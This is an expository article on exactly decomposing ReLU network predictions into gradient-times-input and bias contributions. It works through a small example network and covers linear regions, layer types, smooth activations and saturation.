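# Exact linear decomposition of neural network predictions with Jacobians, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation

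## Neural networks, gradients and contributions that add up

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more scores, such as how strongly the photograph resembles a cat. Exact linear decomposition explains one score for one input by rewriting the score as a sum, with a term for each input feature and a term for each of the constants (called biases) built into the network. For a large family of networks, this sum equals the score exactly. It comes from multiplying together the matrices of derivatives of the network's layers. The terms for the input features are called "gradient times input". Layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that looks quite different, often produces the same numbers.

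The practical reason for breaking a prediction down by feature is that people distrust a score on its own. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of medical diagnosis from tissue images. These images contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, some from image quality and some from poor annotation, and a model trained on little data may come to rely on them. A feature-by-feature account of a prediction could reveal this before anyone uses the model on patients.

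### Contributions in a linear model

In a linear model, there is little dispute that each input contributes its weight times its value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose the person puts 1,000 into x₁ and 50 into x₂, and also expects a fixed 200 whatever happens. The prediction is then 1,050 + 500 + 200 = 1,750. The 200 is the bias, which belongs to neither investment but is needed for the sum to equal the prediction.

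The coefficient of x₂ is almost ten times that of x₁, yet x₁ accounts for twice as much of this person's predicted capital. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call the coefficients global, because they hold for every input, and the products local, because they explain one prediction. Ancona and colleagues draw the distinction differently and call the coefficient itself "local", so the labels are best avoided. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who work with linear models routinely examine the products to debug a prediction. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as one of the main reasons why linear models are so widespread in the sciences.

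How much of this survives in a deep network?

### Layers, weights and ReLU

A deep network stacks many small linear models with nonlinear functions between them. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) calls the standard arrangement a multilayer perceptron. Its input layer holds the features, one or more hidden layers compute intermediate values, and an output layer returns the result. Each hidden unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most important activation function for exact decomposition is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and explanation starts once they are fixed.

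The difficulty comes from the activation function. Without one, as Ye notes, the layers are a composition of affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant), which is itself affine no matter how many layers there are.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows this, and the same network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

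h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + 0.5

The input to explain is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is the forward pass:

| Hidden unit | Sum before ReLU | Value after ReLU | Weight in y | Term in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h₂ | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| h₃ | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the output bias gives y = 4 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Units h₁ and h₂ are active for this input, and h₃ is inactive because its sum is below zero.

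Without the three ReLUs, and with every weight and bias unchanged, the network reduces to y = 4x₂ − 2.5. The x₁ terms cancel, x₂ contributes 4, and the constant −2.5 brings the output to 1.5. For this input, the ReLUs change only h₃, from −1 to 0. This change raises the output to 2.5, and the reduced formula no longer gives the contributions of x₁ and x₂.

The output layer on its own is still a linear model, though, with the hidden units as its features. The last column of the table gives their contributions, and the bias of 0.5 is left over, as the 200 was. But an explanation has to be in terms of the inputs, and h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs through a ReLU, which is not linear.

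### Gradients, Jacobians and the chain rule

A derivative is the obvious substitute for a coefficient. A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed, and the gradient is the list of these rates, one per input. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient the natural analogue of the coefficients for a deep network. They regard the product of the gradient and the feature values as a reasonable starting point, though they go on to criticise it.

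A layer usually has several outputs, so a single list is not enough. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, define the Jacobian as the matrix that collects all the partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. When there is only one output, the Jacobian has one row, and that row is the gradient. The example network consists of three steps, each with its own Jacobian:

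- The weighted sums in the hidden layer have their weight matrix as Jacobian, with rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The biases do not appear in it, since the derivative of a constant is zero.
- The ReLU step works on each unit separately, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. On the diagonal stands 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, which for this input gives 1, 1, 0.
- The output layer has a Jacobian with the single row (2, −1, 1).

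(At a sum of exactly zero the ReLU has a kink and no derivative. For functions of this kind, by a theorem of Rademacher that Blondel and Roulet cite, the points without a derivative form a set of measure zero.)

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a composition is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, with the last step leftmost. Here a 1×3 matrix multiplies a 3×3 matrix, which multiplies a 3×2 matrix, and the result is a 1×2 matrix with one number for x₁ and one for x₂. Each factor must be evaluated at the values from the forward pass. The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the ReLU factor can change. A different input might activate h₃ and change the last diagonal entry from 0 to 1.

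Ancona and colleagues describe the same calculation as a sum over paths. Three paths lead from x₁ to y, one through each hidden unit, and the value of a path is the product of the weights and activation derivatives along it. The path through h₁ has the value 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The path through h₃ has the value −1 × 0 × 1 = 0 because h₃ is inactive. In practice, there is no need to list the paths. Deep learning software already multiplies Jacobians backwards from the output during training to compute how the error depends on the weights, and it can compute the derivatives with respect to the inputs in the same way.

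The coefficient 1.05 holds for any amount of money, whereas a derivative describes only what happens very close to the given input, so it is not obvious that a derivative can serve as a coefficient. In deep networks, the region it describes can be very small. Samek and colleagues ran consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell through VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score itself. They add that in deep ReLU networks the number of jumps in the gradient can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth. A gradient is therefore a poor summary of how the network behaves across inputs. In ReLU networks, however, it can still account for the score at the input where it was computed, provided the biases are included as separate terms.

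### Attribution, completeness and baseline

An attribution, also called a "relevance" or "contribution", is a number given to an input feature to indicate how much it mattered for one prediction. Many methods satisfy this deliberately loose definition, so people add requirements. The most important one here is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output for some reference input. Ancona and colleagues list two other names for it, "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check on the attributions, and think it matters most when someone uses the model's score as a quantity, for example to set insurance premiums, and not just to pick the top label.

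Completeness is a weak requirement. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show this in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* with a rule that satisfies completeness but is useless. The rule divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the output layer of the example network the terms are 4, −2 and 0, so h₁ would get two thirds of 2.5, about 1.67, and h₂ one third, about 0.83. These shares add up to the output, but h₂ gets a positive share even though it lowers the output. Under this rule every feature gets the sign of the prediction, regardless of its actual effect. Bach and colleagues prefer to keep each weighted term with its own sign and spread the bias evenly over the features. This also adds up to the output and is far more sensible, though the bias could be divided in other ways.

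The baseline is the reference input in the definition of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people implicitly use a baseline whenever they assign blame, because calling something a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, the usual baseline is a black image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. If that score is exactly zero, explaining the difference between the output and the baseline score is the same as explaining the output.

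A decomposition of a network's output and an attribution relative to a baseline can have different totals. In the example network, the output is 2.5, and setting both inputs to zero gives hidden values 0, 1 and 0 and an output of −0.5. A decomposition of the output must therefore add up to 2.5, while an attribution that is complete relative to the all-zeros baseline must add up to 3. Samek and colleagues write a feature's contribution as the model's sensitivity to it times its distance from the baseline value, so a feature gets a large share only if the model responds to it and it differs from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, this formula becomes derivative times value.

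One must also choose which output to explain. A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, the logit, and then applies softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total to get probabilities. Most work on attribution explains the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because one can raise the probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. A second reason concerns sums. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider a model that adds two inputs and converts the sum into a probability. With one input at 100 and the other at 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the active input gets the whole rise of 0.5. With both at 100, there is still only 0.5 to share, so each gets 0.25, although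 neither has become less important.

Logit gradients also have a drawback. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that adding the same amount to every logit can change these gradients greatly while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 5x₁ to every logit raises the derivative of each logit with respect to x₁ by 5. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because the added amount cancels. The y of the example network is best thought of as a logit.

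### Where the subject came from

Exact decomposition grew out of two lines of work, one on gradients and one on contributions that sum to the output. In the first, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed the gradient of a class probability as a local explanation for any classifier. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers in 2013, using logits. A linear classifier's score is weights times pixels plus a bias, and they used the gradient in place of those weights near a given image. Their saliency maps show the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, so they rank pixels by sensitivity but do not decompose the score. In the second line, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to write a classifier's output as a sum of pixel contributions, positive for evidence for a class and negative for evidence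 against it. LRP passes the output score back through the network while keeping the total constant from layer to layer. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues connected the two lines by showing that, in networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input if the biases are included in the calculation. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved the same for networks with ReLU and max-pooling in the appendix to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), a short paper mainly about noisy data.

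## Why a ReLU network's output is an exact sum

ReLU is not linear, but for a given input it just multiplies each hidden unit's sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative. The forward pass determines these multipliers. Once they are fixed, the network consists only of additions and multiplications by constants, so it can be rewritten as one weighted sum.

### Multiplying out the layers

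Let z be the list of sums that enter a layer's ReLUs. Let D be the Jacobian of the ReLU step, which is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then ReLU(z) = Dz, which in the example network turns the sums 2, 2 and −1 into 2, 2 and 0. The decomposition depends on the fact that the number that multiplies a unit's sum to give its output is also the slope of the ReLU at that sum.

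Suppose the hidden layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁, and the output layer has weights w₂ and bias b₂. Then

f(x) = w₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = w₂D₁W₁x + w₂D₁b₁ + b₂

A second hidden layer adds two more factors and one more bias term:

f(x) = w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃

At any depth, the network's output is the sum of one term for the input and one for each layer of biases. Each layer's biases pass only through the later layers. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any depth and uses it to turn trained networks, including one for credit risk in home lending, into sets of linear models.

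The factor in front of x is the product of the layer Jacobians, so it is the gradient. In the same way, the factor in front of each b holds the derivatives of the output with respect to those biases. The formula therefore says

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

where j runs over all the biases in the network. The first sum is gradient times input and the second consists of the bias contributions.

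In the example network, h₁ passes 2 × (1, 1) to the gradient, h₂ passes −1 × (1, −1), and h₃ passes nothing because it is inactive. The gradient is (1, 3), and the full decomposition is:

| Term | Value | Derivative of y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias of h₁ | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bias of h₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bias of h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
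| Total | | | 2.5 |

The same algebra appears in the literature under several names. In *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) set the rows of each weight matrix that belong to inactive units to zero, multiplied the matrices, and showed that the product is the Jacobian. They left out the biases, so in their version the output is the Jacobian times the input. They wanted to measure how complicated a function a network had learned, not to explain single predictions. They stacked the gradients for many inputs into one large matrix, the "extended data Jacobian", and computed a complexity score from its singular values. If all the gradients were the same, only one singular value would differ from zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the score rose from 5.99 for networks with one layer to 21.40 for networks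 with four.

Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, include the biases and apply the idea to any neuron, not just the output. They delete the neurons that output zero for the given input, which leaves a chain of linear steps. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, they found that an average of 48% of the neurons in VGG-16 were inactive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, write each common layer type as a matrix.

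The sum can also start at a later layer than the input. Grabska-Barwińska (2020) points out in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* that the output is exactly the sum of any layer's values, each multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it, plus the bias contributions from the layers above. For the hidden layer of the example network, these are the terms 4, −2 and 0 from the forward pass plus the output bias of 0.5.

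### The same identity from scaling

Another proof needs no matrices. Suppose for now that the network has no biases. Doubling the input then doubles every sum in the first layer, which doubles every ReLU output, and the same happens in each later layer. In general, f(kx) = k·f(x) for every k above zero, a property called positive homogeneity. The rule is limited to positive k because a negative k would switch active units off and inactive ones on.

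Now differentiate both sides with respect to k. On the left, the chain rule gives the gradient at kx times x, and on the right only f(x) remains. Setting k = 1 gives

f(x) = x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + x₂·∂f/∂x₂ + …

This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, applied to a network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state it as Proposition 2 of *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* and prove it by taking a tiny step from x to (1 + ε)x. The output grows by ε·f(x) by homogeneity and by ε times the dot product of the gradient and x by the definition of the gradient, so f(x) equals that dot product.

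Without its biases, the example network has the sums 3, 1 and −1, the hidden values 3, 1 and 0, and the output 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. The gradient is still (1, 3), so gradient times input adds up to 2 + 3 = 5. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to 10.

With the biases back in place, scaling the input no longer scales the output by the same factor. At (4, 2) the full example network returns 7.5, which is three times 2.5. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows the problem with the function ax + b. When the input is multiplied by zero, the function returns b, while proportional scaling would require 0.

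Srinivas and Fleuret get around this by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, a standard trick from linear models. The first hidden unit of the example becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − u₁), with u₁ = 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the scaling argument applies if the extra inputs scale with x. Each extra input adds a term 1 × ∂f/∂u, which by the chain rule equals the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. For u₁ this term is −2, as in the table. The result, their Proposition 3, is the identity derived earlier from the matrices.

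*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) derives the identity with binary masks and credits this form of it to Srinivas and Fleuret. Srinivas and Fleuret cite earlier work, including the 2016 paper by Kindermans and colleagues, for the observation that gradient-based attributions become complete once they include the biases.

All the biases can be treated as weights on one extra input if every layer passes that input on. In *OMENN* ("One Matrix to Explain Neural Networks"), Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues (2024) append a 1 to the input, put each layer's biases into its weight matrix, and add an entry that copies the 1 to the next layer. Every layer is then a matrix multiplication. For the example network and this input, the product of all the matrices is the single row (1, 3, −2.5), and multiplying it by (2, 1, 1) gives 2.5.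 This form is compact, but it merges the four bias contributions into one number, −2.5.

The input terms do not always add up to what the network would output without its biases, because removing the biases can change which units are active. The two agree at (2, 1) because the same units stay active. At (0.5, 0.25), only h₂ is active in the full network, and the input terms are −0.5 and 0.25, which add up to −0.25. Without the biases, h₁ is also active, and the output is 1.25.

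### Linear regions

The decomposition depends on the input because the masks do. Sudjianto and colleagues call the list of ones and zeros, one for each hidden unit, the activation pattern. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. Inside a region every D is constant, so the network is one affine function, with one gradient and one set of bias contributions. For example, moving from (2, 1) to (3, 1) raises the x₁ term from 2 to 3 and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the output rises to 3.5.

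The example network has six linear regions:

| Active units | x₁ + x₂ | Position of x₂ | y in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | above 1 | below x₁ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | above 1 | between x₁ and x₁ + 1 | 4x₂ − 2.5 |
| h₁, h₃ | above 1 | above x₁ + 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 |
| h₂ | below 1 | below x₁ | −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| h₂, h₃ | below 1 | between x₁ and x₁ + 1 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 |
| h₃ | below 1 | above x₁ + 1 | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 |

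Three units allow eight patterns, but h₂ and h₃ are never both inactive, which rules out two. The input (2, 1) lies in the first row's region, where the constant, −2.5, is the sum of the bias contributions. This constant differs from the network's output at (0, 0), which is −0.5, because the first row's formula does not hold at the origin.

Sudjianto and colleagues show that every region is convex, because linear inequalities define its boundaries. Each further layer cuts the existing regions into smaller ones. Their toy network, with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units, has 22 regions, although 64 activation patterns are conceivable. For L hidden layers of width k and d inputs, they cite a maximum number of regions that grows like k to the power dL. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), experiments on trained networks typically find slower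 growth, polynomial in the number of ReLUs with the input dimension as the exponent. The number is still enormous for an image with thousands of pixels. Sudjianto and colleagues also warn that in networks with too many parameters, a region may contain only one training example, in which case its linear model describes very little besides that example.

Within a region, however, the linear description is exact. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the gradient to predict how a small step changes the output, and its error normally shrinks with the square of the step size. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) notes that for networks with ReLU and max pooling, the error is exactly zero for small enough steps. In the example network, any step from (2, 1) shorter than about 0.71 stays inside the region, since the nearest boundary is the line x₁ = x₂.

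The formula's coefficients are unique because it is exact throughout a region. At a single input such as (2, 1), a different formula, 1.25x₁, also gives 2.5, with no x₂ term or constant. But suppose two affine functions, wx + b and vx + c, agree on an open set, meaning a set that contains a small ball around each of its points. Their difference is zero on that set, so its gradient, w − v, is also zero. Hence w = v, and so b = c. Any other network that computes the same function near x therefore has the same gradient and total constant.

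How that constant is divided among individual biases, however, depends on how the network is built. For example, a fourth hidden unit could replace the output bias of 0.5 if it ignored both inputs, had a bias of 0.5 and fed into y with weight 1. The network would still compute the same function, but the 0.5 would come from a hidden bias instead of the output bias.

### On the boundary between regions

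On a boundary, at least one ReLU has an input of exactly zero, where it has a kink and no defined slope. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on measuring how fast a ReLU network's output can change, therefore treats the Jacobian as defined only where every ReLU's input is nonzero. This condition is slightly too strict, because the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere and so has slope 1 at zero, even though both of its ReLUs have a kink there.

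A program that computes the Jacobian by multiplying out the layers still has to pick a slope for ReLU at zero. For this function, choosing 0 gives a total slope of 0 and choosing 1 gives a total slope of 2, both of which are wrong. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that this "formal" Jacobian equals the true one almost everywhere, so such errors are rare.

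A unit whose sum is zero outputs zero whether its entry in D is 0 or 1, so the terms still add up to the network's output, but the individual terms can change. At (1, 1), the example network outputs 1.5 and the sum at h₃ is exactly zero. Szymanski and colleagues count such a unit as inactive, which gives the gradient (1, 3) and input terms of 1 and 3. Sudjianto and colleagues count it as active, which gives the gradient (0, 4) and input terms of 0 and 4. The biases contribute −2.5 in both versions, so both add up to 1.5, but x₁ has a nonzero term only under the first convention.

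Mathematicians usually keep all the candidate gradients. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the generalised, or Clarke, gradient of ReLU at zero is the whole interval from 0 to 1. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that a network's Clarke gradient at a boundary consists of the gradients of the neighbouring regions and all their weighted averages. At (1, 1), this set is the line segment from (1, 3) to (0, 4). If a single gradient is needed, the paper suggests the shortest one in the set, which here is (1, 3).

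Measured data with many decimals almost never lands on a boundary, but artificial inputs may. In the example network, the all-zeros input lies on a boundary because h₃ receives exactly zero.

### Which layers keep the identity

Practical networks contain more than fully connected layers and ReLUs. Duan and colleagues list other components that keep a network affine within each region, including convolutions, mean and max pooling, residual connections, batch normalisation at inference, and activations such as leaky ReLU. The identity also holds for networks with these components, provided every constant they add is counted as a bias.

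A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Li and colleagues show how to write this operation as a matrix. A 2×2 grid that moves in steps of two over a 4×4 image turns 16 pixels into 4 outputs, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same four weights in different columns and zeros elsewhere. The layer adds the grid's single bias at every position, so the bias's contribution is a sum over positions. Mean pooling, which averages small patches of an image, is a convolution with equal weights.

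Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. If a patch holds 3, 7, 1 and 4, the output is 7, which is the same as multiplying the patch by the row (0, 1, 0, 0). Like a ReLU mask, this row depends on the input but stays the same for small changes. With max pooling, the position of the largest value in each patch must therefore stay fixed within a linear region, as must the set of active units. An input is on a boundary when two values tie for the largest in a patch.

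A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the block acts as Wx + b on the given input x, the result is (W + I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of 0, so D holds 0.01 in those places. Hesse and colleagues give a general condition for such activations to preserve scaling. The slopes for positive and negative numbers may differ, but both pieces must pass through zero. A ReLU capped at 6 is also made of straight pieces but fails this condition. Its slope above the cap is 0, yet it still outputs 6, and neither the gradient nor the network's own biases account for that 6.

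In practice, batch normalisation is the most likely source of error in the calculation. The layer subtracts a mean μ from each value, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, it computes μ and σ from the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the others. At inference, both are stored constants, and the layer is affine, with slope γ/σ and constant β − γμ/σ. (Software adds a tiny number to σ² to avoid dividing by zero.) If μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the layer maps a value z to 0.5z − 1. Counting only β as the bias gives 0.5 instead of −1, and the sum will not match the output. Srinivas and Fleuret call constants such as −γμ/σ "implicit biases" and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

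Transformers use layer normalisation and attention, which compute their scales and weights from the current input even at inference. The identity therefore fails for these layers unless one treats the scales and weights as constants.

### Why smooth activations break it

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function, commonly GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Like ReLU, GELU multiplies its input z by a number m(z) between 0 and 1, but GELU's multiplier changes gradually with z. By the product rule, the slope of z·m(z) is m(z) + z·m′(z). For ReLU, m′ is zero away from the kink, so the slope equals the multiplier. For GELU, the two generally differ, so the derivatives no longer reproduce the output.

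Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to extend the idea of an implicit bias. For each unit they take the part of the activation that the slope misses, σ(z) − z·σ′(z), where σ is now the activation function, and add it to the list of biases. For ReLU this is zero. For GELU it restores the exact total. (Wróbel and colleagues describe Srinivas and Fleuret's method as limited to ReLU and leaky ReLU, which overlooks this extension.)

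Szymanski and colleagues do the same for a whole network at once, by defining the bias as the output minus gradient times input. This makes the sum exact for any differentiable function, but only by definition. For x² at x = 3, gradient times input is 6 × 3 = 18 and the output is 9, so the "bias" is −9, although the function has no constant term. In a ReLU network, the bias terms come from actual parameters and stay the same throughout a region, whereas an implicit bias from a smooth activation generally changes with every input.

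Wróbel and colleagues use the multiplier m(z) instead of the slope. They support this choice with the case z = −0.75, where GELU outputs −0.17 but has a slope of almost exactly 0. Gradient times input therefore attributes the whole −0.17 to the implicit bias and none of it to the input. Using the multiplier, which is about 0.23, attributes all of it to the input. Li and colleagues likewise compute a rescaling factor for each unit, layer by layer, because the Jacobian gives the wrong matrix for GELU and similar functions.

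Putting GELU into the example network in place of ReLU shows how far apart the two sums can be. The input is again (2, 1), and the figures are rounded:

| Term | ReLU | GELU, slopes | GELU, multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2.34 | 1.64 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| The network's own biases | −2.5 | −2.76 | −2.43 |
| Implicit biases | 0 | −0.46 | 0 |
| Output | 2.5 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Both GELU columns add up to the output, but their contributions for x₁ differ by 0.7. The uniqueness argument doesn't apply here because it requires a region where the network is affine, and there is none around (2, 1). Only the slopes correctly predict the effect of small changes. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.0117, as the slope of 1.17 implies. The multipliers reproduce the output at (2, 1), but their coefficient of 0.82 for x₁ would predict a rise of only 0.0082.

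## What gradient times input measures

In the example network, x₁ contributes 2 to an output of 2.5. Contribution, which is how much x₁ adds to the sum, is one of at least three different measures of the importance of x₁. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when x₁ changes slightly, and the removal effect is how far the output would fall without x₁.

In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, the coefficients measure sensitivity, which helps someone decide where to put more money. The products are the contributions, which show where the capital came from. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing sensitivity methods only with each other, and contribution methods only with each other, because the two groups measure different things.

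Leaving out one of the investments would lower the capital by exactly its contribution, because in a linear model the removal effect equals the contribution. In a ReLU network, the gradient still gives the sensitivity and gradient times input still gives the terms of an exact sum, but the removal effect can differ from the contribution.

### Removing a feature from the example network

Removing a feature usually means setting it to a baseline value, which is zero here. At (2, 1) the output is 2.5, and the contributions are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

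| Input | Sums before ReLU | y | Fall in y | Contribution of the removed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ set to 0: (2, 0) | 1, 3, −2 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ set to 0: (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient times input is correct for x₂ but wrong for x₁, because h₃ is inactive at (2, 1) and so doesn't affect the gradient there. When x₁ falls from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1, as the gradient predicts. Below 1, h₃ becomes active, and its increase cancels any further fall in the output.

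Ancona and colleagues write the removal effect as the feature's value times the average slope as the feature goes from zero to its actual value, with the other features fixed. For x₁, the slope is 0 over the first half of that range and 1 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the removal effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Gradient times input replaces the average slope with the slope at the actual value. Shrikumar and colleagues accordingly described it in 2016 as a first-order approximation of the change from setting the input to zero.

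Removal effects are also an imperfect standard, because they do not add up. Setting both inputs to zero lowers y by 3, but setting each to zero separately lowers it by 1 and 3, a total of 4. No pair of attributions can match all three results. Ancona and colleagues call a method "sensitive-n" if the attributions of any n features add up to the change from removing those features together. They prove that none of the methods they compare, including gradient times input and removing one feature at a time, has this property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In that case, all the methods agree.

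### How far the prediction reaches

Gradient times input gives the correct removal effect whenever the changed input lies in the same linear region as the original. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that these regions are convex, so if both inputs belong to one region, the straight line between them does too, and the slope is constant along it. One forward pass on the changed input is therefore enough to check whether the result is guaranteed. At (2, 0) the active units are h₁ and h₂, as at (2, 1), so the prediction for removing x₂ is correct. At (0, 1) h₃ is active, so the prediction for removing x₁ is not guaranteed. The same check works for partial changes. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1.5 keeps the same units active and lowers y by exactly 0.5.

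In trained networks, the guarantee covers only small changes to the input. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region. They also measured how much any single pixel can change before the image leaves its region. The median was 0.0053, and the largest value for any test image was below 0.09. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, erasing a white pixel is a change of 1. A training penalty that favours large regions raised the median about tenfold without loss of accuracy, but this is still far smaller than the change needed to erase a white pixel.

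The prediction can still be useful outside the region, since the slopes in neighbouring regions may be similar. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) erased the pixels that different methods ranked highest for turning one MNIST digit into another. Gradient times input did about as well as a method that averages slopes over a long path, and they concluded that the failures described next are not common on MNIST. These failures are common enough elsewhere to have motivated two well-known alternatives.

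### Saturation and thresholds

A feature is saturated when it has already had its effect on the output, so changing it slightly has little or no further effect. The gradient is then zero or close to it, and so is gradient times input.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with a small network that has one ReLU. With both inputs at 0, the ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. With both inputs at −1, the ReLU is inactive and the network outputs 0.1. The function 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) behaves this way. At (−1, −1) both gradients are zero, so gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs, even though they lowered the output from 0.5 to 0.1 by switching the ReLU off.

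They saw a similar failure in a model of DNA. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish sequences of 200 letters that contain both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG from sequences that contain only one of them. In the sequence they plotted, gradient times input highlighted CAGATG but missed GATA, while their method, DeepLIFT, gave large scores to both. They knew the right answer because they had inserted the patterns themselves, but one sequence cannot show how often this failure happens.

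Removing one feature at a time does not solve the problem of saturation. An example from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues is equivalent to the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either input to 0 leaves it at 1 because the other input is enough on its own. Both gradients are also zero at this point, yet setting both inputs to 0 together lowers the output to 0. The exact decomposition still holds at (1, 1), but it assigns the whole output to the constant 1, which is a bias.

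Smooth functions saturate too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a case that corresponds to f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input at x = 1 is therefore also 0.034, about 3% of the actual change.

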